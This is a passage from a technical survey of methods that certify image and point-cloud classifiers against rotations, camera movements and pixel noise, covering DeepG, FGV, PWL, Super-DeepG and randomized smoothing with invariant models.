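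The final lines are between 0.015 and 0.025 apart, compared with 1 for the constant limits of 0 and 1. If step 3 had used a single piece, the upper line would have had to rise by 0.054 instead of 0.0037.

DeepG saves work in step 3 by splitting only the pieces where the error might still be largest, and it stops when the remaining uncertainty falls below a chosen tolerance. In real images, a pixel's value often bends more sharply with the angle than in this example. For a pixel in an MNIST digit rotated by up to 45°, Balunović and colleagues first obtained the lower line 1.07 − 0.90θ, with θ in radians, and then had to lower it by 0.10.

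They compared DeepG with interval enclosures on 100 images per dataset. The percentages below leave out images that the network misclassified before any transformation, so they are higher than certified accuracy as defined earlier. Shearing slants the image. The last row also includes small changes in brightness.

| Data and transformation | Broken by an attack | Certified, intervals | Certified, DeepG |
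|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° and shearing ±2% | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 |

For rotation on CIFAR-10, the network classified 74 of the 100 images correctly. Of these, the attack broke eight and DeepG certified 65, leaving one undecided and giving a certified accuracy of 65%. The combined transformations left far more undecided. In the last row, the attack broke no image and DeepG certified only a third.

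### Why smaller intervals help

Cutting the range of angles into pieces makes each enclosure tighter. Between 0° and 60°, the brightness of the pixel at (0, 2) rises to 1 at 30°, when the source point crosses the white line, and then falls to 0.27. The best single pair of lines enclosing this peak is 0.87 apart on average. Cutting the range at 30° reduces the average gap to about 0.03.

Splitting the range of angles into smaller pieces tightens linear bounds more than constant (interval) bounds. Where the pixel value varies smoothly with the angle, halving the size of a piece roughly halves the gap between constant bounds but quarters the gap between linear bounds, because only curvature contributes to the linear error. With 1° pieces, the constant bounds for the pixel at (0, 2) are up to 0.035 apart, while the best linear bounds are less than 0.0001 apart. Interval methods therefore need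 far more pieces to reach the same precision.

The size of the pieces has a large effect on certification. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues ran DeepG on an MNIST network for rotations of ±30° and certified 86% of 100 images with 6° pieces and 98% with 1° pieces. The network's clean accuracy on these images was also 98%, so 1° pieces were enough to certify every image it classified correctly.

The verifier must run once per piece, and combining transformations multiplies the number of pieces. If each of four parameter ranges needs ten pieces, the verifier must run 10,000 times.

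### Semantify-NN, FGV and PWL

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) introduces Semantify-NN, which expresses the transformation as extra layers in front of the network. The extended network takes the transformation parameter as input, so an existing verifier for pixel noise can certify a range of parameters directly.

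This works best for transformations that a ReLU layer can represent exactly. On a scale where hue h runs from 0 to 6, for example, the formula for the red channel contains the factor

1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5).

Mohapatra and colleagues report certified ranges 100 to 1,000 times as large as those obtained by converting geometric changes into pixel noise. Splitting the range into pieces enlarged the certified ranges by another 100% to 300%.

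Rotation is harder because it involves sines, cosines and products of interpolation weights. Each operation needs its own bounds, and the errors accumulate. DeepG avoids this by treating the final brightness as one function of the angle. Yang and colleagues describe Semantify-NN as strictly less precise than DeepG.

Yang and colleagues chose speed over precision in their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV). It computes intervals for each pixel's source coordinates, then for the interpolation weights, then for the brightness, and passes the brightness intervals through the network. The coordinate and weight intervals depend on the angles and the image size but not on the picture, so FGV computes them once and reuses them for every image. Typically more than 99% of the weights are zero, and FGV stores only the others.

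The intervals lose information before they reach the network. Suppose a source point lies on a column of white pixels, between 0.3 and 0.4 of the way from one row to the next. The weights of its two neighbours then lie in [0.6, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.4]. They always add up to 1, so the interpolated pixel has a brightness of exactly 1, which is white. But interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent and gives a brightness between 0.9 and 1.1. FGV compensates by splitting the range of angles into a huge number of pieces, as small as 0.0002° for CIFAR-10.

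FGV is fast enough to use during training. For each small batch of training images, Yang and colleagues draw a random angle θ and minimize

κ · loss(θ) + (1 − κ) · worst-case loss(θ − ν, θ + ν).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the rotated images. The second uses the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bounds on the other classes' scores. FGV computes these bounds over a small interval around θ. The weight κ balances accuracy against certifiability. This method is called certified geometric training (CGT).

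With CGT, FGV certified 94.2% of the 10,000 MNIST test images for rotations of ±30°, taking 0.00045 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, it certified 63.2% for rotations of ±10°, with a clean accuracy of 80.5%. On the 100 images that Balunović and colleagues had used, it certified 65%. DeepG certified the same percentage on its own network, but that network's clean accuracy was only 71.2%. Training for the verifier therefore preserved more clean accuracy at the same level of certification. For combined changes in scale, rotation, contrast and brightness on MNIST, FGV certified 92.6%, compared with 34% for DeepG.

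Yang and colleagues also certified a network that predicts steering angles from road images. Its output is an angle rather than a class, so they bounded the predicted angle when the picture rotates by up to 2°. After ordinary training, the bounds covered the full range from −90° to 90°. After CGT, they were 5.4° wide on average, and the average error on unaltered pictures fell from 6.07° to 5.36°. Ordinary training with dropout, a standard method against overfitting, had a slightly lower error on unaltered pictures, 4.85°, but its bounds were just as uninformative as those from ordinary training without dropout.

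In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead made the enclosure tighter than DeepG's. Their method, PWL, bounds each pixel from above by the lower of two lines and from below by the higher of two lines. For the pixel at (0, 2) between 0° and 60°, one upper line can follow the rise and the other the fall, which reduces the average gap from 0.87 to about 0.44. A second lower line doesn't help here, because the higher of two lines can follow a valley but not a peak. Batten and colleagues similarly found that using two lines helps most when the curve has a single sharp corner.

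They argue that a precise network verifier such as VENUS takes a lot of computation, so it is better to run it once on a tight enclosure than many times on small pieces. For a convolutional MNIST network and rotations of 10° without cutting the range, they certified 48% of 50 images, compared with 20% using single lines with the same verifier.

The advantage shrinks once the pieces are small. For rotation and shearing on CIFAR-10, PWL certified 66% of correctly classified images, compared with 65% for single lines with VENUS and 54.2% for DeepG. So most of the improvement over DeepG came from the second stage, where VENUS replaced the looser DeepPoly.

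### Super-DeepG

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues concluded that DeepG's lines were precise enough but took too long to compute. Their version, Super-DeepG, can compute the same kind of bounds for all pixels at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

DeepG fits its lines by running a linear programming solver for each pixel. Super-DeepG replaces the solver with a formula. The best lower line must touch at least one of the sampled points, because otherwise it could move up and reduce the gap. Super-DeepG therefore finds the best lower line through each sampled point. The other points limit the slope to an interval, and the average gap is smallest at one end of it. The best of these lines gives the same result as the solver. Ten sampled angles were enough in practice.

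For step 3, DeepG cuts the range repeatedly, and each cut depends on the previous one. Super-DeepG instead uses N equal pieces from the start, as in the example above. To limit the extra shift to a tolerance ε, it needs

N ≥ L · (width of the range) / (2ε),

where L is the limit on the slope of the error. With L = 0.00344 per degree, a width of 30° and ε = 0.0017, this gives about 30 pieces.

The table compares the methods on two networks that Balunović and colleagues trained to resist pixel attacks. The certified share is calculated over all 100 images, including misclassified ones.

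| Data and range | Method | Interval size | Certified (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | FGV | 0.0025° | 70 | 2.81 |
| MNIST, ±30° | PWL | 6° | 91 | 28.3 |
| MNIST, ±30° | DeepG | 6° | 86 | 48.38 |
| MNIST, ±30° | Super-DeepG | 6° | 86 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, ±30° | DeepG | 1° | 98 | 210.72 |
| MNIST, ±30° | Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | FGV | 0.00002° | 23 | 44.40 |
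| CIFAR-10, ±10° | DeepG | 1° | 65 | 2,389.70 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | Super-DeepG | 1° | 65 | 1.90 |

These results weaken the case for PWL's more complicated enclosure. PWL certified more than Super-DeepG with 6° pieces, but with 1° pieces Super-DeepG certified 98% and still took under half a second. The PWL figures come from Batten and colleagues' own paper, which describes the MNIST test as ten pieces of 3°. That would cover only half of the range from −30° to 30°, so the comparison may not be exact.

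Super-DeepG was 526 times faster than DeepG in the MNIST test with 1° pieces, partly because of the hardware. Super-DeepG ran on a GPU, while DeepG has no GPU version and ran on an older processor inside a software container, which Cohen and colleagues say slowed it down. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Yang and colleagues measured 78 seconds per image for DeepG, with the same 65% certified. Super-DeepG is about 41 times faster than that.

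FGV's result on CIFAR-10 depends heavily on how the network was trained. On a network trained with CGT, Super-DeepG and FGV certified the same 63% in about one second per image. On the network in the table, which was not trained for FGV, smaller intervals raised FGV's share from 6% to 19% and then to 23%. Another tenfold reduction in interval size certified no more images and took 443 seconds per image.

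In exact arithmetic, FGV should eventually certify every image that is robust with some margin, because the bounds approach the network's true scores as the pieces shrink. The plateau therefore points to rounding errors or to the implementation, but Cohen and colleagues do not explain it.

Super-DeepG also works on Tiny ImageNet, whose images are larger. For rotations of ±5°, it certified 18% of 100 images, taking 3.73 seconds per image. The network had a clean accuracy of 59% and was not trained for geometric robustness. FGV reached 10% before it ran out of memory. With CGT, Yang and colleagues certified 13.1% on a seven-layer network and 17.4% on a larger one, but the clean accuracies of those networks were only 26.0% and 32.2%. On this dataset, a precise verifier with a more accurate network did at least as well as a fast verifier with networks trained for it. However, the 18% is uncertain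 by about four points because it comes from only 100 images.

A deterministic certificate is only as reliable as the limit L. If L is too small, the program shifts the lines too little and the enclosure may miss real rotations. Super-DeepG reuses PWL's code for L. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt PWL in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* and added parameter values that the original search for the steepest slope had omitted. Neither team reports whether this omission affected any certificate. Users of these tools could compare L with slopes measured at many closely spaced angles, as Durand and colleagues did for their own version.

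### When the camera moves

Rotating a picture about its centre reproduces only one camera movement, a roll about the viewing direction. Durand and colleagues also certify networks against other movements, using homographies, which map one view of a flat surface, such as a runway or a road sign, to another.

Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ (yaw). With coordinates measured from the image centre and the focal length f in pixels, the output pixel at (u, v) has its source point at

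u′ = f · (f sin ψ + u cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ),  v′ = f · v / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ).

The denominator creates the perspective effect by enlarging one side of the picture and shrinking the other. It would make the formula break down at large angles, between 72° and 90° in their tests, but they certify far smaller ranges. They bound the slopes of these new formulas, then fit and shift the lines as PWL does. For ordinary rotations of 5° on MNIST, their version took 7.0 seconds to compute each image's bounds, compared with 87.6 for the original.

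At the centre of the picture, a yaw of ψ moves the source point by f · tan ψ pixels. A certificate for yaw must therefore specify the focal length as well as the angle. Durand and colleagues had to choose focal lengths for their benchmark images. The formula holds for any scene if the camera only turns, but if the camera also changes position, the scene must be flat and nothing may block the view.

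They applied the method to a network for pilots that detects whether the runway is visible. The network had been trained without any robustness objective. They certified 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

Certification also became harder with larger movements. These are the shares of MNIST images certified for yaw from 0° up to each angle:

| Largest yaw | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
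|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified (%) | 76 | 68 | 57 | 41 | 25 | 0 |

The type of padding mattered mainly for small movements. For yaw of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, the certified share was 34% with black padding, 33% with grey, and 42% with either repeated border pixels or mirrored padding. For yaw of up to 5°, it was between 7% and 9% with every type. On a set of German road signs, Durand and colleagues certified no images for any of six camera movements, even with mirrored padding. The verifier ran out of time in 178 of those checks.

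They interpret these results as evidence that the networks are vulnerable, but a missing certificate does not show this. VENUS is exact for the enclosure, but the enclosure includes images that no camera movement produces, and the network may misclassify only those. Wider ranges add more of these images. Durand and colleagues mention cutting the range into pieces as the usual remedy, but the benchmark results are for whole ranges. Cutting might raise the certified shares considerably, given how much smaller pieces helped Super-DeepG. An attack that found actual camera angles at which the networks fail would show how many of the uncertified images are vulnerable.

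### Has anyone verified an equivariant network?

In 2022, Schuchardt and Günnemann wrote that no white-box certificates existed for rotation-invariant models. White-box certificates are computed from a network's weights, as in bound propagation. The geometric verifiers published since then do not provide such certificates, because Yang and colleagues, Batten and colleagues, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, and Durand and colleagues all report results for networks without built-in rotation symmetry. Balunović and colleagues mention architectures designed for geometric robustness only as a source of empirical evidence, although exact quarter-turn invariance guarantees the same prediction at those four angles.

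There is no obvious technical obstacle to applying bound propagation to a G-CNN. Once the filters have been rotated, each group convolution is an ordinary convolution with four times as many feature maps and some repeated weights. The maximum over orientations can be written with ReLUs, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), and verifiers already handle both convolutions and ReLUs.

The DeepG benchmark networks would be a convenient starting point. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks meet the width condition for exact quarter-turn equivariance because every layer with a stride of 2 has 4 × 4 filters and one row of padding on each side. The Tiny ImageNet network does not meet it because it uses 3 × 3 filters with a stride of 2 and an even image width. All three would also need to pool over orientations and positions before their dense layers.

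A verifier would then have to check only the angles from −45° to 45° to certify the full circle, provided it rotates images about their exact centre, as FGV does but Super-DeepG's published formula does not. The more important unknown is how tight the bounds would be. A G-CNN trained on rotations resisted attacks better than an ordinary network with the same training, so there may be more images to certify. But a G-CNN also has more intermediate values to bound, and taking the maximum over orientations could loosen the bounds further. Certifying an ordinary network and a G-CNN with the same training and similar clean accuracy would show which effect is larger.

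## Certifying rotation combined with pixel noise

A classifier certified separately against rotation and pixel noise may still fail when both occur together, because the rotation certificate covers only images without noise and the noise certificate covers only unrotated images. The combination is easiest to certify for point clouds, because rotating them involves no interpolation. Rotating an image avoids interpolation only for quarter turns, so other angles need a bound on how much the rotation changes the pixel values.

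### Why Gaussian smoothing keeps a classifier invariant

Let X be a list of points, and define the size of such a list as the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The attacker shifts the points by Δ, which has a limited size, and then rotates the result by R. For point clouds, the order of these two steps makes no difference, since R(X + Δ) = RX + RΔ and RΔ has the same size as Δ.

Schuchardt and Günnemann take a base classifier f that is exactly invariant to rotation and smooth it in the usual way. The program adds Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the received cloud, many times over, and takes a vote of f's answers. They prove that the vote is invariant too. For any class c,

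P[f(RX + ε) = c] = P[f(R(X + R⁻¹ε)) = c] = P[f(X + R⁻¹ε) = c] = P[f(X + ε) = c].

The second equality holds because f is invariant. The third holds because the noise has the same spread in every direction, so rotating it leaves its distribution unchanged. The same proof works for shifts, reflections and renumbering of the points. It would fail for most rotations if the program added more noise vertically than horizontally.

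The program has to add the noise first and then choose a canonical pose for each noisy copy. Any jumps that canonicalization can cause are then part of f, and they don't affect the certificate because Gaussian smoothing does not require f to be continuous. If the program chose one pose before adding noise, a jump would happen outside the vote and the certificate would not cover it.

### Undoing the best rotation

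Suppose f returns the top class on at least a share p of the noisy copies of X. The vote then gives the same answer on every cloud within r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) of X. Since the vote is invariant, it also gives this answer on every rotated copy of those clouds. A received cloud X′ is therefore safe if some rotation brings it close enough to X:

min over R of ‖RX′ − X‖ < r.

Schuchardt and Günnemann call this the orbit-based certificate. It works for any invariant classifier and any valid certificate around X, so the radius does not have to come from smoothing.

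In the plane, the best angle has a simple formula. If the points of X are (aᵢ, bᵢ) and those of X′ are (aᵢ′, bᵢ′), it is the direction of the vector

(Σ(aᵢaᵢ′ + bᵢbᵢ′), Σ(aᵢ′bᵢ − bᵢ′aᵢ)).

In three dimensions, a singular value decomposition of a 3 × 3 matrix gives the best rotation. If f is also invariant to shifts, the program first subtracts each cloud's average position. If f is instead invariant to the order of the points, a standard matching algorithm finds the best pairing in polynomial time.

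Finding the best numbering and rotation together is much harder, and there is no efficient exact method. An approximate alignment is enough if it brings X′ within r of X, because the minimum distance over all alignments cannot be larger. With a poor alignment, a safe cloud may go uncertified, but no false certificate can result.

The alignment is needed only to check a particular attacked cloud. An r of at least 0.1 is enough to certify X against every displacement smaller than 0.1 followed by any rotation.

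### The numbers for a two-degree turn

Schuchardt and Günnemann converted MNIST digits into flat clouds of 1,024 points, with an average size of 10.67. Turning a flat cloud of size s by an angle θ moves it by 2s · sin(θ/2), so a 2° turn moves a digit of average size by 2 × 10.67 × sin 1° = 0.37.

With σ = 0.1 and 10,000 samples, the largest possible radius is about 0.32, because even a unanimous vote shows only that p is at least 0.9993, with 99.9% confidence. Plain smoothing therefore cannot certify a 2° rotation, even before the attacker adds any noise.

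The table adds a random displacement of size 0.1 to the movement caused by the rotation. In 2,048 dimensions, the two are almost perpendicular, so their combined size is approximately the square root of the sum of their squared sizes. The last two columns give the share p needed for a certificate.

| Turn | Distance from the original | p needed, plain smoothing | p needed, orbit-based |
|---|---|---|---|
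| 0° | 0.10 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| 1° | 0.21 | 0.983 | 0.841 |
| 2° | 0.39 | 0.99994 | 0.841 |
| 10° | 1.86 | practically 1 | 0.841 |

After the program undoes the rotation, the remaining distance is at most 0.1 for any angle. Plain smoothing could certify the 2° row with about 120,000 unanimous votes, but no practical number of votes would certify the 10° row.

The certified noise is small for each point. If a displacement of size 0.1 is spread evenly over 1,024 points, each point moves by about 0.003, on a scale where the whole digit fits into a circle of radius 1. An attacker could instead apply the whole displacement to a single point, which would then move by 0.1.

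### The worst invariant classifier

The orbit-based certificate uses the invariance of f only after the radius is computed. The radius comes from the worst case among all classifiers, including those that are not invariant. Schuchardt and Günnemann also derive a tight certificate, the best possible given only p and the invariance of f. They look for the invariant classifier that returns the top class on a share p of the noisy copies of X but returns it least often on the noisy copies of X′.

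An invariant classifier gives the same label to all rotated copies of a cloud, so its output depends only on the cloud's orbit, the set of those copies. The problem is then to distinguish the orbits of noisy copies of X from those of noisy copies of X′ with a statistical test. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test compares the ratio of the two likelihoods with a threshold.

The likelihood of an orbit is the average of the Gaussian density over all its members. After cancelling the factors that don't depend on the rotation, this leaves

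β_X(Z) = average over all rotations R of exp(⟨RZ, X⟩/σ²),

where ⟨RZ, X⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The certificate then takes three steps.

1. Define the worst classifier, which returns the top class on a cloud Z exactly when β_X′(Z)/β_X(Z) is at most κ.
2. Choose κ so that this classifier returns the top class on a share p of the noisy copies of X.
3. Compute its share on the noisy copies of X′. The prediction is safe if this exceeds one half.

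In two dimensions, the average has a closed form, a Bessel function of two sums of products. The program estimates κ and the final share by sampling four normally distributed numbers at a time. It does not have to run the network again, so a bound with 100,000 samples takes 0.59 seconds. In three dimensions, the program has to integrate numerically to compute the averages. A bound with 10,000 samples then took 6.3 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds in two dimensions.

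### Shifts and rotations differ

For shifts, the tight and orbit-based certificates are identical. Plain smoothing's worst case is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold. Once the program has removed the average displacement Δ̄, the weights are proportional to Δᵢ − Δ̄. Moving all points by the same vector t changes the sum by t · Σ(Δᵢ − Δ̄), which is zero. The worst-case classifier is therefore already invariant to shifts, so knowing that f is invariant cannot rule it out.

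A classifier with a flat boundary cannot be invariant to rotation, because in the plane a half turn replaces every Z by −Z and reverses the sign of the weighted sum. Rotation invariance therefore rules out plain smoothing's worst-case classifier, and every rotation-invariant classifier loses fewer votes than that one. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that the tight certificate is strictly stronger whenever X′ is not an exact rotation of X and p lies strictly between 0 and 1.

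The gain can be large when the noise is much larger than the cloud, even for scaling, which involves no rotation. With σ = 0.5, a cloud of size 0.01 and p = 0.8, the orbit-based certificate covers scaling up to a distance of about 0.4, while the tight certificate covers it up to 0.73.

The gain disappears as the cloud grows relative to σ. The noise then turns the cloud only slightly, so the nearby part of its orbit is almost straight and a rotation behaves like a shift. The smoothed classifiers stayed above 50% accuracy only for σ up to about 0.25. The average MNIST cloud is over 40 times that size, and the average cloud from ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects, is over 75 times that size.

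### What the experiments found

Schuchardt and Günnemann tested this on MNIST and ModelNet40. They made two standard point-cloud networks invariant by averaging their outputs over several poses, and used a third network that combines the poses through attention. They merged the digits 6 and 9 into one class.

For each test object, they drew ten random displacements of size 0.1, rotated each displaced cloud by up to 10°, and counted how often the classifier's label for the original was correct and provably unchanged. With σ = 0.1, the share certified by plain smoothing fell almost to zero at 2° on both datasets, while the share certified by either invariance-aware certificate hardly changed with the angle. The results were the same at other noise levels and for rotations of up to 90°.

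In the main comparison, the tight certificate certified no case that the orbit-based certificate missed. It sometimes certified slightly fewer cases, because the program estimates it from samples and has to use a cautious lower bound. There is little reason to compute the tight certificate for clouds of this size, since the orbit-based version is simpler and takes almost no time once p is known.

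Adding shift invariance helped more. On scaled MNIST clouds with σ = 0.2, the team certified no digit beyond a distance of about 0.62 with rotation invariance alone, but still certified some at 0.8 with both invariances. Scaling a cloud that is not centred on the origin also shifts it, and the certificate with both invariances removes that shift.

### Outputs that should turn with the input

Some tasks need an output that rotates with the input instead of staying the same. If a molecule turns, for example, the forces on its atoms should turn with it. Schuchardt and colleagues extend the definition of robustness to such tasks. A prediction f(X) is robust if, for every rotation R and every X′ within ε of X,

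‖f(X) − R⁻¹f(RX′)‖ ≤ δ.

The definition rotates the output back with R⁻¹ before the comparison, so it counts only errors that the rotation doesn't explain. If f is exactly equivariant, R⁻¹f(RX′) equals f(X′), so an ordinary certificate against pixel noise also covers noise combined with rotation. If f is not equivariant, the certifier has to check every rotation, even if the task itself is equivariant.

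Smoothing preserves equivariance if the base model, the noise distribution and the rule that combines the noisy outputs all transform correctly. The combining rule needs the most care. For example, the coordinatewise median does not always rotate with the vectors. The median of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) is (0, 0). Rotating the vectors by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0), whose median is (0, 0.71), but rotating the original median gives (0, 0).

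When the outputs rotate, their average rotates with them, but certifying the average requires known limits on every output value. Schuchardt and colleagues instead use center smoothing, which returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half the outputs. Rotations preserve distances, so this ball and its centre also rotate with the outputs.

They applied center smoothing to DimeNet++, a network that predicts molecular forces, on eight molecules. For displacements of up to 2 femtometres, the certified limits on the change in the forces were on average 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's ordinary test error. But neighbouring atoms in a molecule are roughly one ångström, or 100,000 femtometres, apart. The certificates are therefore useful against small errors in measurements or earlier simulation steps, which is the use the team presents, but offer little assurance against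 a deliberate attack.

### Smoothing over the rotation as well

Randomizing the rotation can still certify a point-cloud classifier that is not invariant. TPC (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) does this by extending transformation-specific smoothing from images to point clouds. 3DeformRS (2022) similarly extends DeformRS, an image method that smooths over deformations. Both methods work with any base classifier, but each certificate covers a limited range of transformations.

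For rotations about one fixed axis, a certificate that includes noise follows directly from the Gaussian theorem. The program turns the received cloud by a random angle with standard deviation σ₁ and then adds noise with standard deviation σ₂ to every coordinate. Suppose the attacker displaces the points by Δ and turns the cloud by γ. Measured in a frame that turns with the cloud, the attack shifts the centre of the angle distribution by γ and the centre of the noise by Δ. The vote is safe if

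√(γ²/σ₁² + ‖Δ‖²/σ₂²) < Φ⁻¹(p).

The certificate therefore covers less noise at larger rotations, and vice versa. With σ₁ = 20°, σ₂ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, it covers rotations of up to 25.6° without noise, but only 16° with noise of size 0.1. With an exactly invariant base classifier and the same p and noise level, the certificate would cover as much noise at any angle as it does here without rotation.

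The program can get the same result without an invariant network by drawing the rotation uniformly from the whole group. The attacker's rotation then has no effect on the vote, and the condition reduces to ‖Δ‖ < σ₂ · Φ⁻¹(p). But a network trained on upright objects may again have a low p when rotations are drawn from the full circle.

Built-in invariance and randomized smoothing can also complement each other. Schuchardt and colleagues note that smoothing over random changes of scale preserves rotation equivariance. A rotation-invariant classifier smoothed this way would therefore be certified for a range of scales at every orientation.

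### Images: quarter turns

A quarter turn Q of a square image only rearranges its pixels. If the program adds independent noise of the same spread to every pixel, rearranging the noise leaves its distribution unchanged. For a G-CNN f that is exactly invariant to quarter turns,

P[f(Qx + ε) = c] = P[f(Q(x + Q⁻¹ε)) = c] = P[f(x + ε) = c].

The smoothed G-CNN is therefore invariant too, and the orbit-based certificate applies. A received image x′ is safe if one of its four orientations lies within r of x. Finding the closest orientation takes four subtractions. The certificate requires every layer with a stride to meet the width condition, because the second equality would not hold if the G-CNN were only approximately invariant.

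The flat-boundary argument also shows when this certificate is tight, meaning that it cannot be improved. It is tight if the remaining difference between the aligned images looks the same after a quarter turn, as a uniform change in brightness does, because the worst classifier is then itself invariant. For any other difference, a tight certificate would be stronger, but Schuchardt and Günnemann have not derived one for images.

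For a 10° turn, the argument fails at two points. The G-CNN is not invariant to such a turn, so its answer on the straightened image doesn't guarantee its answer on the image it received. Interpolation also prevents straightening from restoring the original image, and the difference would use up part of the radius.

A smoothed G-CNN can still reduce the work of certifying other angles. Its vote is invariant to quarter turns, so a certificate for rotations from −45° to 45° followed by ℓ2 noise extends to all angles, as it does without smoothing.

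### Images: other angles with smoothing

TSS, the smoothing method of Li and colleagues, can cover noise as well as rotation. It certifies a range of angles if every rotated image lies within a distance M of a checkpoint and M is less than the smallest certified radius R. Noise of ℓ2 size ρ, added after the rotation, moves the image by at most ρ more. The condition for the composite threat is therefore

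M + ρ < R.

In the earlier 5 × 5 example, R was 0.32. Four checkpoints between −30° and 30°, with 1,000 fine angles per gap, gave M = 0.309, which was small enough to certify rotation alone but not rotation with noise of 0.05. More fine angles would not help, because the true distance is 0.302 and adding 0.05 to it already exceeds R. With five checkpoints at −30°, −15°, 0°, 15° and 30°, and 200 fine angles per gap, M falls to at most 0.258. Adding 0.05 gives at most 0.308, which is below R, so the composite certificate holds.

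With more checkpoints, M keeps shrinking and almost the entire radius becomes available for noise. The price is a vote at every additional checkpoint.

Brightness changes need their own random parameter. On a CIFAR-10 image, adding 0.1 to every value is an ℓ2 change of about 5.5, far beyond any practical radius. If the program also randomizes the brightness with standard deviation τ, the Gaussian theorem gives the condition

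√((M + ρ)²/σ² + b²/τ²) < ½ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

for brightness changes of up to b. It has the same form as the condition that Li and colleagues derive for brightness with contrast.

For rotation with brightness changes and ℓ2 noise of up to 0.05, Li and colleagues certified 64.2% of CIFAR-10 images at ±10° and 26.6% of ImageNet images at ±30°. For rotation alone, they certified 70.6% and 30.4%. Adding brightness changes and noise lowered the certified share by 6.4 and 3.8 points, but these figures do not separate the effect of noise from that of brightness.

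The certified noise is very small. With 256 brightness levels, an ℓ2 size of 0.05 allows a one-level change to at most 162 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or a 12-level change to a single value. These results show that TSS can handle all three changes together, but rotation and brightness make up most of the certified threat. Certifying visible noise would need a much larger share of R, and probably a larger σ.

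### Images: other angles with bound propagation

Bound propagation handles ℓ∞ noise by widening the enclosure. If a pixel's brightness lies between l and u for all angles in a piece, then after noise of up to ε it lies between l − ε and u + ε. If the verifier uses lines instead of constant limits, it shifts the lower line down and the upper line up by ε. This adds only images that the noise can produce, because the attacker can choose the noise at each pixel independently.

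In the two-neuron network, interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of 0.2 on the score gap h₂ − h₁ for x₁ in [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ in [0.2, 0.4]. Noise of size ε reduces this bound by 4ε, so the certificate fails once ε reaches 0.05. At ε = 0.1, the input intervals widen to [0.4, 0.8] and [0.1, 0.5], and linear bounds still certified the answer for these intervals. A more precise verifier can therefore certify the same network against more noise.

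Cutting the range of angles into smaller pieces does not reduce the part of the enclosure that comes from noise. For angles from 0° to 30°, DeepG's lines for the pixel at (0, 2) were between 0.015 and 0.025 apart. Noise of ε = 8/255 moves them apart by another 2ε ≈ 0.063, so most of the final width comes from the noise. Pieces as small as FGV's would help little here, because the rotation's contribution only needs to be small compared with 2ε.

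The network's robustness to pixel noise then becomes the main limit. The composite threat includes noise on the unrotated image, so the share of images with a composite certificate cannot exceed the share that is robust to noise alone. Training therefore has to cover both rotation and noise. Certified geometric training could do this by widening the pixel intervals by ε before it computes the worst-case loss.

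For ℓ2 noise, limiting the change in each pixel to ±ρ gives a valid but loose bound. On CIFAR-10, the resulting box contains noise up to 55 times as large as the attacker may use. A verifier with linear bounds can avoid most of this looseness. If its final lower bound on the score gap is Σ wᵢxᵢ plus a constant, ℓ∞ noise lowers the bound by at most ε · Σ|wᵢ|, and ℓ2 noise by at most ρ · √(Σ wᵢ²). The bounds at the inner layers must account for the noise in the same way.

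Geometric verifiers' published results on combined changes mostly cover changes that affect all pixels together, such as the combinations of scaling, rotation and contrast that DeepG and FGV certified on MNIST. These combinations have only a few parameters, whose ranges the verifier can split into smaller pieces. Independent noise has one parameter per pixel value, so we can't tell from those results how many images could be certified against rotation followed by noise.

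### Why the order matters on a pixel grid

An attacker could also add the noise first and then rotate the noisy image. With black padding, interpolation is a weighted sum whose weights depend only on the angle, so R(x + δ) = Rx + Rδ, the rotated image plus the rotated noise. Rotation can change the size of δ in an image, though not in a point cloud.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, noise added after the rotation is the stronger threat. Each value of Rδ averages up to four values of δ, so its magnitude cannot exceed the largest of theirs. A certificate for rotation followed by noise of size ε therefore also covers noise of size ε followed by rotation.

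The reverse is not true, because interpolation smooths out fine patterns. In the 30° example, the output pixel at (1, 1) had weights of 0.402, 0.232, 0.232 and 0.134. If the noise alternates between ε and −ε like a chessboard, it changes this pixel by only 0.07ε. An attacker who adds noise after the rotation can change the same pixel by the full ε.

Under an ℓ2 limit, rotation can make the noise slightly larger. Suppose δ changes only the centre pixel of an image with an odd width, by 1. After a 45° turn, the centre pixel still changes by 1, and each of its four neighbours changes by (1 − 0.707)² = 0.086, so the ℓ2 size grows from 1 to 1.015. A certificate for noise of 0.05 after the rotation therefore does not automatically cover noise of 0.05 before it.

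A correction factor solves this. Let K be the largest total weight that any original pixel receives across all output pixels, at any one angle in the range. Since the weights for each output pixel sum to at most 1, the size of Rδ is at most √K times that of δ. A certificate for noise of size up to √K · ρ after the rotation therefore covers noise of size up to ρ before it. In the example, the centre pixel's total weight is 1 + 4 × 0.086 = 1.34.

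The nested votes of Fischer and colleagues need the same factor even if the attacker adds the noise after rotating the image, because the program rotates the received image, including the noise, again.

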